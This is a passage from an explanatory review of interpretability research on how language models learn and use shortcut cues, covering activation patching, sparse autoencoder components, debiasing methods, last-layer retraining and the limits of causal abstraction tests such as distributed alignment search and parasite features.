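They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The results count against a separate mechanism for each combination of gender and case, and they show that the form *der* matters in its own right. The evidence for memorisation is weaker, because a model could work out gender and case by rule and only then choose a word. An update to this last step that made *die* more likely wherever *der* was the leading candidate would spill over in the same way and change many of the same weights. Invented nouns, like those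 Sukumaran and colleagues used for French gender, would test memorisation more directly.

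## Finding a shortcut inside the network and reducing its effect

Erasing a property can show that a model uses it, but not which parts of the network produce or use it. When researchers know the cue, they can trace it through the network and then try switching off the parts that carry it.

Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between word positions, followed by an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A head assigns an attention weight to each position it can read from and takes the weighted sum of what it reads. Heads and MLPs both add their output to the vector already at each position, so a researcher can measure what each one contributes.

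### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names as cues in film reviews and traced their effect through GPT-2. They shortened the reviews to two sentences and paired one actor with positive reviews and another with negative ones. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews. They tested each review with its original name and with each planted name.

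| Review | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A name that contradicted the review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every review with a contradictory name wrong. With names in 0.1% of the reviews, accuracy still fell by 4 points even when a name matched the label only 80% of the time.

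To find the parts responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which takes three runs of the model.

1. Run it on a review that contains the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same length and gender, and store the output of every part.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one part's output with the stored one. If the answer shifts, that part was carrying some of the name's effect.

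Path patching replaces the output of one part of the network and passes the replacement only to chosen later parts. This shows whether the part affects the answer directly or through other parts.

Most of the direct effect came from one attention head in the last layer, and a smaller part came from two heads in the layer before. Eshuijs and colleagues call these label heads. No MLP had much direct effect, but the MLPs, especially the first, changed the label heads' input at the name's position. The MLPs therefore seem to add information about the actor at that position, and the label heads move it to the final position, where the model gives its answer.

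As a check, they ran reviews with neutral names and inserted, along this route only, the signals stored from reviews naming the "negative" actor. This reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point drop in accuracy that the actor's name caused on positive reviews, and 11.4 points of the 16.6-point gain on negative reviews. The route therefore carries more than half of the shortcut's effect, but a substantial part travels by other routes.

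Eshuijs and colleagues describe the label heads as making premature decisions. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vector at the actor's name contains nothing about the words that follow. If a review names the actor and then complains of falling asleep, the label information at the name can't reflect the complaint. "Premature" is a little strong, though, because the model answers only at the final position, which also receives information from the rest of the review.

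They turned this finding into a method for scoring words, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label. The score of word *i* is then the sum, over those heads, of

*A*ᵢ · *LD*(*x*ᵢ*W*),

where *A*ᵢ is the head's attention to the word from the final position, *x*ᵢ is the word's vector, and *W* is the matrix the head applies to what it reads. *LD* converts the result into a difference between the scores of the two labels. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a name whose content favours "negative" by 5 points. The name then scores 2 points, while a word with the same content and 2% of the attention scores 0.1.

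HTA separated planted names from neutral ones about as well as LIME, an older method, and it needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000 altered copies of each text. HTA also left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. But HTA identifies positions in the text without showing what information the model uses there. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that a model might gather its conclusion about a whole sentence at the final full stop, and HTA would then highlight the full stop. Similarly, a high score for "he" would not show whether a head was using the word's case or the fact that it is a pronoun.

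Finally, they switched off the heads that HTA had selected.

| Review and name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, "negative" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, "positive" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. Nearly all of the remaining drop was in negative reviews, where the "positive" actor still lowered accuracy by 11 points. This is a good result for such a simple repair, but an actor's name is an unusually convenient cue because it appears in one place in the text. A cue such as word overlap is spread over two sentences and may not pass through so few attention heads.

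### Removing components by hand

An attention head often does several jobs, so switching it off can remove more than the cue. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked with the components of sparse autoencoders instead. An autoencoder of this kind rewrites a vector *x* as

*x* = *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + ... + error,

where each *v* is a component's direction and each *f* is how active the component is. Setting one *f* to zero removes that component and leaves the others alone. The error term contained 1 to 15% of the variation in the vectors, and the method keeps it in place so that the model still receives the full vector.

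Removing thousands of components one at a time would take thousands of runs. Marks and colleagues instead estimated each component's effect by multiplying the change in its activity by the slope of the model's output with respect to that activity. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components. For greater accuracy, they averaged the slope over ten points.

They first tried this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons (single entries in the model's vectors) were needed to account for half. For agreement across a relative clause, some components detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of a phrase or clause after the subject, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. This looks much more like using grammar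 than copying the nearest noun. However, the components they labelled by hand accounted for only 21% of the model's performance on the task.

Their procedure for removing shortcuts, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Find the components that most affect a classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each component and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Remove the components judged irrelevant.
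4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the task of telling professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training set, all professors were men and all nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Of the 67 components that SHIFT found, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

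| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier doesn't use gender, its predictions should agree with gender 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to this without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. With further training, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. This training used the same one-sided biographies, but with the gender components removed, the classifier could learn little from them except profession.

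The experiment was easier than most real cases because Marks and colleagues had designed it and knew that gender was the unwanted cue, and because text about women is easy to recognise. Grammatical cues would be harder for a person to identify. A component for nominative case and a component for subject-like pronouns would both be most active on "he", "she" and "they", so reading those examples would not show which was which. The person would have to check both components on "him", or on another language.

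Lee and colleagues also note that an autoencoder's components depend on the text used to train it. In one case they describe, a component for refusing requests came from chat data and did not carry over to ordinary web text. If profession and gender go together in an autoencoder's training text, a component that seems to link them may play a different role in text where they don't, and removing it may not fix the bias.

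### Grammatical components shared across languages

Other languages can provide the missing comparison, because they mark the same grammatical features on different words. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for components shared across many languages. They used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, which was built for 23 languages. For each grammatical feature and language, they trained a linear probe on a middle layer, then found the 32 autoencoder components that most influenced the probe.

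Up to half of these components were the same across languages. One component was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every component shared by at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so a few very general components accounted for most of the drop.

This is stronger evidence for a general feature than a high score in one language. Removing a component that responded only to a list of Spanish pronouns would not affect a probe for Turkish. But the removals show what the probes use, and don't test whether the model uses it too. The probes take as input the sum of all the word vectors in a sentence, which makes the sentence's length easy to detect. Longer sentences are more likely to contain any given feature, so length is a possible proxy cue that would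 be shared across languages.

Different features also shared some components. On average, two features shared 13.9% of their multilingual components, and masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words such as French *il* ("he"), which mark both at once. A component that responds to masculine singular words would help either probe detect its feature.

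They therefore tested the components by steering, which means setting a component to an artificial level while the model writes. The model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single component at a multiple of its highest normal activity. For each translation, they checked whether the intended feature changed, for example from present to past tense, and whether the probes for the other features gave the same results as before.

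Adjusting a single component was often enough to change the intended feature, though not for every feature, and it usually left other features unchanged. The levels needed tuning for each feature and language, and some settings produced nonsense such as endless repetition. The same kind of probe was used to select the components and evaluate the translations, so a shortcut in the probes could affect both steps. However, readers can see the changed tenses and pronouns in the sample translations. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some components with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

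### Comparison with simpler detectors

If autoencoder components correspond to meaningful properties, a probe built on them should be better at avoiding spurious cues, or should at least reveal them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes built on a small number of components with ordinary probes built directly on the model's vectors.

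The component probes gave no overall advantage, even with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight datasets with shifted test data, they often did worse than plain logistic regression. One component seemed to detect the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, because it was active on the English words but never on the French ones.

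Kantamneni and colleagues also tried an automated version of SHIFT. A language model ranked eight components by relevance to the task, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks this raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. A third task seemed to need all eight components. They conclude that the problem was more often the relevant component failing to generalise than the presence of spurious components.

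Components did reveal some spurious cues. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a component that responded mainly to full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But when they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments of other text, it too was most active on punctuation, so this simpler method would have led them to the same flaw.

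The result on grammaticality was more favourable. One component appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of its supposed errors on a standard dataset were due to wrong labels. Logistic regression also found wrong labels, but on the sentences that three large language models together judged to be mislabelled, the component was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

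This is consistent with the SHIFT experiment, in which a person removed components from inside a working classifier. But finding a suspicious component is weak evidence for the value of autoencoders in particular, unless someone has checked what a plain probe would have found. Components have one practical advantage over a single probe, which mixes all its cues into one direction, because they split a classifier's behaviour into several pieces that a person can inspect separately.

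### How fine-tuning builds the shortcut

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, studied when shortcuts based on word overlap appear in BERT. They fine-tuned the 24-layer version on between 25 and 16,000 pairs from MNLI. After each round, they trained logistic regression probes to predict the correct answer from layer 23 for pairs from both MNLI and HANS, the test set in which word overlap does not predict the answer.

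| Fine-tuning pairs | Probe accuracy on MNLI | Probe accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |
| 8,000 from MNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 85% |

HANS was slightly easier than MNLI until the model had seen 1,000 pairs. Between 1,000 and 8,000 pairs the HANS score dropped sharply, and it stayed well below the MNLI score from then on. The difference was largest in the last five layers. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux say they can't fully explain the drop, but they conclude that the overlap shortcuts are absent after pretraining and develop during fine-tuning.

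These shortcuts very likely come from fine-tuning, since the labels that reward them come from MNLI. The probe scores are less direct evidence of this than they seem. A probe trained on HANS labels can't use word overlap, because every HANS pair has it. The gap therefore shows that fine-tuning on MNLI made MNLI answers easier to read than HANS answers, which might happen to some extent without any shortcut. Scores around 60% before fine-tuning also make a shortcut hard to detect, although DeBERTa, a later model, showed the same pattern with scores near 70%.

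After 16,000 pairs, BERT's answers on HANS were still at chance, while the probe reached 72%. BERT therefore evidently contained some of the information needed for HANS but did not use it. The amount is uncertain, because a second probe also stayed near chance on HANS. That probe was trained without labels to find a direction that gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure for tracking a shortcut during training. It trains one linear probe for the label and another for the cue, then computes

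alignment = |**t** · **c**| / (‖**t**‖ ‖**c**‖),

where **t** and **c** are the two probes' weights. This is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ignoring its sign. The idea is that a readable cue does little harm unless it lies along the direction that the model uses for the label.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, on data with three cues. In one case, 99% of the negative reviews were in capitals and 99% of the positive ones were in lower case. Llama's accuracy on normal text was then 49%, compared with 93% without the cue, and alignment was fairly high (0.28 in one set of runs). When the cue was a label such as "Speaker 1:", probes detected it perfectly, but alignment was only 0.007. Singh treats the speaker label as nearly harmless.

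Low alignment doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut, though. In the same runs, Llama lost 14 points when the speaker labels disappeared, about as much as the 15 points it lost when word overlap stopped predicting the answer. In another set of runs, it lost 30 points because of the speaker labels.

High alignment can also come from the probes' training data. In the two-number model of case from the previous section, a case probe trained to separate "he" from all other words has weights (2, 1), and a pronoun probe has weights (0, 1). Their alignment is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the case probe is trained only on pronouns, its weights are (1, 0) and the alignment is zero. The representation is the same both times, so alignment means little unless the label and the cue vary independently in the probes' training data.

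Singh also added a penalty on alignment during training. The penalty raised accuracy without the cue by exactly 10.0 points in all four tests on capitals and word overlap, and lowered it by exactly 0.2 points in both tests on speaker labels. Different models and tasks are very unlikely to produce such identical changes by chance, so the penalty needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

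### What debiasing leaves in the representation

Most methods for debiasing a classifier change how it is trained, without examining the network's internals. A common approach first trains a weak model that learns only the easy cues, then trains the main model to focus on the examples the weak one gets wrong. One version, called product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the results, and trains the main model to reduce the error of the combined prediction.

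Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9, and the example's effect on the main model's update is proportional to the remaining 0.1. If the cue is misleading and the weak model gives the correct label only 0.1, the effect is proportional to 0.9. The conflict example therefore has nine times the effect of the first example, whereas in ordinary training the two would have the same effect.

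Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, asked whether debiasing methods remove the cue from BERT's representations. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with several of these methods, then trained probes to detect whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. For each probe they calculated compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the probe (one bit per label) divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the cue is easier to extract.

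| Training | Compression, overlap cue | Accuracy on HANS conflict items for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 73% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74% |

Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less certain when the weak model is confident, and debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that are easy for the weak model. Every method made the answers less dependent on overlap but made overlap easier to extract from the model's representations. Each increase in the strength of the focal loss also raised compression. Results from probes for ordinary linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number, changed very little.

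The pattern did not always hold. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary model and still did better on HANS. Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, at 0.29 to 0.76, and negatively correlated for negation words on MNLI. Each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models.

A readable cue may even be useful, because a model must be able to identify pairs with high overlap to treat them more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov make a similar point about negation, which a model needs to understand the sentence. Their results are a problem mainly for people who want to remove the information, for instance because it concerns a person's gender, and for people who use a probe to check whether debiasing has worked.

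### Retraining only the last layer

If the representation contains both the target property and the cue, changing how the final layer weighs them may be enough to reduce the shortcut's effect. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They took networks that had learned shortcuts during normal training and retrained only the last layer, using a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicted the label. On standard image and text tests, this matched or beat much more elaborate methods.

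The earlier two-feature logistic regression, in which the larger cue dominated at first, shows why balancing the cue against the label can work. If the cue instead agrees with the label in exactly half of the examples, the average of the label times the cue is zero. When training starts again from zero weights, the cue's weight stays at zero, however large the cue is, and the target feature gets all the weight.

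Retraining the last layer can only use what the earlier layers already provide in a suitable form. The HANS probe of Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, which was close to a retrained last layer, raised accuracy from chance to 72%, while fine-tuning the whole network on a mixture of MNLI and HANS let a probe reach 85%. Retraining the last layer also requires labelled examples that separate the cue from the target property, so somebody must already know the cue. SHIFT works without such examples but relies on a person who can recognise the cue on sight.

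### When debiasing helps

Debiasing against a known cue can push a model towards an unknown one. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two planted cues each. One was a particular word or number, which the debiasing method targeted. The other was a match between the two inputs, which represented an unnoticed cue. The table shows how often BERT's answers followed each cue before and after debiasing with product of experts. A value of 0.50 means no reliance on the cue. The last column gives BERT's accuracy on items without either cue.

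| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 95% → 94% |
| Which sum is greater | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83% → 81% |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 50% → 50% |
| Synonym or antonym | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 68% → 70% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100% → 94% |
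| Pronouns that need common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50% → 51% |

The method removed the targeted cue every time, so all six models would have looked repaired on a test for that cue alone. But reliance on the hidden cue rose in every case, and became almost total on the two tasks that BERT could not do at all. Giving less weight to examples with the targeted cue had much the same effect. Confidence regularisation caused a smaller shift to the hidden cue on the hardest tasks, but the model still didn't learn those tasks.

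Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden cue from the data, leaving only the shortcut that debiasing targeted. Accuracy on the greater-number task rose from 87% to 95%, but on divisibility and common-sense pronouns it stayed at about 50%. Debiasing helped when BERT could learn the target property but had an easier option, and did not help when BERT couldn't learn the property from those examples. Which properties are too hard to learn depends on the model. DeBERTa-large, which is stronger than BERT, also switched to the hidden cue, but the researchers did not test anything close to today's largest models.

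In the synonym task, product of experts and reweighting worked better with larger training sets. Deleting every example that contained the cue worked badly when most examples contained it, because few examples remained. Wrong labels made most of the debiased models rely more on the hidden cue.

Very reliable cues are particularly hard for methods that learn from a model's mistakes. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. Singh tried it on the reviews in capitals and lower case. The first Llama model made only 7 mistakes in 10,000 training examples, so there was almost nothing to reweight, and the second model was slightly worse on normal text than one trained in the ordinary way.

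## How causal tests can credit a model with a feature it does not use

Erasing a feature, as in amnesic probing, tests whether a model can do a task without it. Activation patching can instead replace the feature's value with its value from a different input, to test whether the output changes as predicted. The researcher usually has to search for the part of the representation to replace, and the search can find a feature that the model doesn't use. A successful result can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, even though the researcher has to predict a particular answer instead of just a drop in accuracy.

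### Swapping a value between two inputs

These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and tests whether the network behaves like it when both undergo the same changes. For example, an algorithm for subject-verb agreement might first compute a variable *v* = *f*(*x*), which records whether the subject of sentence *x* is singular or plural, and then choose a verb *y* = *g*(*x*, *v*).

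*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The first is the base and the second is the source. If the algorithm runs on the base but takes *v* from the source, it returns *g*(base, *f*(source)), which is "are".

To make the same swap in the network, the researcher needs to know where the network stores *v*. Suppose it is a single direction *a* of length 1, and *b* and *s* are the network's vectors for the base and the source. The swap is then

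*b*′ = *b* + (*a* · *s* − *a* · *b*)*a*.

This gives the base the source's value along *a* and leaves everything at right angles to *a* unchanged. If singular subjects have a value of −1 and plural subjects a value of 1, swapping a plural source's value into a singular base adds 2*a*. The swap succeeds if the network then gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Strictly, the network implements the algorithm only if their outputs agree for every pair of base and source. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps on which they agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

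Early versions of the test swapped whole neurons, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find directions in the network's activations to swap instead.

1. Rotate the base and source vectors with a matrix *R*.
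2. Replace the first few entries of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

A perfect score on a causal test can be misleading, as one result from Geiger and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a part of BERT's representation that behaved like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with 100% accuracy. A further search split this part into two pieces that stored the identities of the two words, with 97 to 98% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT had stored the two words there, rather than the relation between them.

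DAS has since become a standard method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for locating causal variables in *MIB*, an interpretability benchmark. DAS performed best, while sparse autoencoder components did no better than single neurons. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high interchange accuracy to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis.

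### Dormant directions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that a successful swap can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In their explanation, this can happen when the swap is made along a direction halfway between a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The disconnected direction has different values for the two inputs but no effect on the output, while the dormant direction has the same value for both inputs but would change the output if altered. The swap picks up the difference from the disconnected direction and writes part of it onto the dormant one, which changes the output.

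Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron would give the same output, but here the third neuron keeps its old value of 1.

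They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, two people such as Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model has to fill in "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads write the order of the names into the residual stream (the running vector to which every head and MLP adds its output), and later heads read and use it. An MLP between them contributes almost nothing, yet DAS found a direction inside it that seemed to carry the order of the names. In the table, a figure above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

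| What the researchers swapped | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Everything inside the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 internal values but an output of only 768, so at least 2,304 of its internal dimensions are disconnected from the output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on these dimensions. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect without the disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real feature. They also found a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

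Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as normal in distributed representations. They argue that a direction can be faithful even if it has a disconnected part. In the toy network, even the third neuron has a disconnected part, because some combinations of the second and third neurons cancel out in the output. They calculate that the third neuron keeps only 20% of its effect without this part, so the test would reject the right answer.

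Makelov and colleagues got the 20% figure without rescaling the remaining part to length 1, although the swap formula requires it. With rescaling, the third neuron keeps its whole effect, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network. They call the distinction between the illusory and faithful directions artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory one look like the faithful one. Their argument relies more on GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix the inside of an MLP with other components.

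Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own, because several components often contribute to the same signal. Their swap worked better in a second experiment, where it made a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just return the source's answer.

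The accuracy objection is strong against the GPT-2 Small example, but it would not help against a spurious feature that changed nearly every answer.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem that can arise without a disconnected or dormant direction. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as the subject's gender. A steering direction changes some aspect of the output, such as whether the verb is singular or plural. The model may use both directions for different purposes, but the search can link them and create an apparent causal feature, called a parasite feature.

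Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but gives it no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. But a swap along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the model's number direction can make the verb depend on the subject's gender, so that "The woman next to the counter" appears to take "are". Real models don't have inert neurons like this, but they often represent properties that a given task doesn't require, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense.

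A plain rotation uses the same direction to read the difference between two inputs and to write the change. A more general linear map can use two directions:

*b*′ = *b* + (*r* · (*s* − *b*))*w*,

where *r* is the read direction, *w* is the write direction, and *r* · *w* = 1. A search with such a map can read gender and write number, and can make the change larger than the difference it read.

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem, under three assumptions, about when this works. Let *h* be the model's vector for any input, and let *d* and *t* be the discriminative and steering directions, each of length 1.

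1. **Steering.** The output takes one form whenever *t* · *h* is above a threshold *τ*, and the other form whenever it is below −*τ*.
2. **Discrimination.** *d* · *h* is above some positive number *δ* for every input with the property, and below −*δ* for every input without it.
3. **Separation.** The directions *d* and *t* do not lie on the same line, and

gap / spread > (max + *τ*) / (2*δ*).

Here "max" is the largest size of *t* · *h* across all inputs, and "gap" is the smallest distance between the size of *t* · *h* and the threshold. "Spread" is the largest difference along *d* between two inputs in the same class.

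The third assumption comes from two requirements on the swap. Let *m* = *w* · *t*, the factor by which a difference along *d* becomes movement along *t*. A swap between classes must move far enough to cross the threshold from any starting point, so 2*δm* must exceed max + *τ*. A swap within a class must not cross it, so *m* times the spread must be less than the gap. An *m* that meets both requirements exists exactly when the inequality holds. The assumptions do not require the model to connect the two directions.

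### An example with gender and number

Suppose a model represents each subject with two values. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", give or take 0.1. The second is −1 for singular subjects. The model outputs "is" if the second value is below −0.5 and "are" if it is above 0.5. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so "is" is always correct.

With *δ* = 0.8, the gap is 0.5, the spread is 0.2 and the maximum is 1, so *m* can range from about 0.94 to 2.5. This example uses *m* = 1, *r* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). Under the invented algorithm, masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

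| Base | Source | Vector after the swap | Model's verb | Invented algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" (−1, −1) | "woman" (1, −1) | (1, 1) | "are" | "are" |
| "woman" (1, −1) | "man" (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | "is" | "is" |
| "man" (−1, −1) | Another man | (−1, −1) | "is" | "is" |
| "woman" (1, −1) | Another woman | (1, −1) | "is" | "are" |

In the first row, gender seems to control the verb because the swap has written the gender difference into the second value, which is the only value the model uses to choose a verb.

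The last row shows that the theorem needs one more condition. Causal abstraction requires agreement on every pair, including a sentence paired with itself, so the model's ordinary answers must already match the algorithm's. The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the model's output unchanged, but that output matches the algorithm's only if it did before the swap. Here, running the model on "The woman next to the counter" without any swap would refute the algorithm. The theorem is therefore most worrying for algorithms that already give the same answers as the model, such as a correct procedure for addition.

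A plain rotation would not quite work in this example. Its best direction is (1, 1)/√2, which moves "man" from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), between the two thresholds. If the gender values were −2 and 2, the same direction would move "man" from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model would choose "are". Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions. The classes must be further apart, with *δ* greater than max + *τ*, because a rotation can't amplify the difference it reads.

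### Finding parasites in real models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more general than a rotation. They rotated the whole vector, applied an invertible linear map to the first two values, and then swapped the first value.

They first tried the gender example on Pythia-1b, the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences at the last token of the subject and tested it on 50 others. They measured success with the log odds-ratio that Arora and colleagues had used:

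log [ *p*("is") / *p*("are") before the swap × *p*("are") / *p*("is") after it ].

Zero means no effect, and each additional unit multiplies the relative odds of "are" by about 2.7. The richer map had a strong effect in many layers and was strongest in layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker but not negligible effect.

The second experiment tested a hypothesis that a researcher might propose. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes two-digit addition, with a variable for whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Swapping the second sum's carry variable into the first should make the model answer 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but plain rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. The richer map found an apparent carry variable that worked very well in swaps, especially in layer 20.

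A successful swap with a richer map could mean that the model stores the carry in a form that rotations miss. To check this, Sutter and colleagues treated the two values to which they had applied the linear map as coordinates on a plane. They moved randomly chosen test prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed.

In both experiments, the two classes of input were separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other. The original prompts of both classes lay in a region where the output did not change, so a sum that needs a carry could move to where the other sums normally lie and keep its answer. The swap changed the answer only by moving the sum out of that region. Swapping both values at once should therefore have little effect, much as swapping the whole MLP did in GPT-2.

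By contrast, when Pythia handled real subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produce matching verbs, so one direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. The log odds-ratio was 4.3 in layer 2, the best layer.

The positions of the prompts are better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals. The linear map can stretch the plane, so directions that are perpendicular in the plot may not be perpendicular in the model, but stretching can't move a prompt from one output region to another. The comparison is limited because it includes only one real feature.

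Sutter and colleagues also removed the plane from Llama's representation at layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The loss was slightly larger than for random planes, but a model that had lost the carry altogether would make far more mistakes, because nearly half of random two-digit sums require a carry.

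### Whether the two directions are really unrelated

A parasite feature must join directions that are "causally independent" in the model. Sutter and colleagues admit that this is hard to define, but offer two conditions they think are generally sufficient. First, the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as the subject's gender and the verb's number. Second, the directions don't interact in the model's computation, meaning that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the steering direction.

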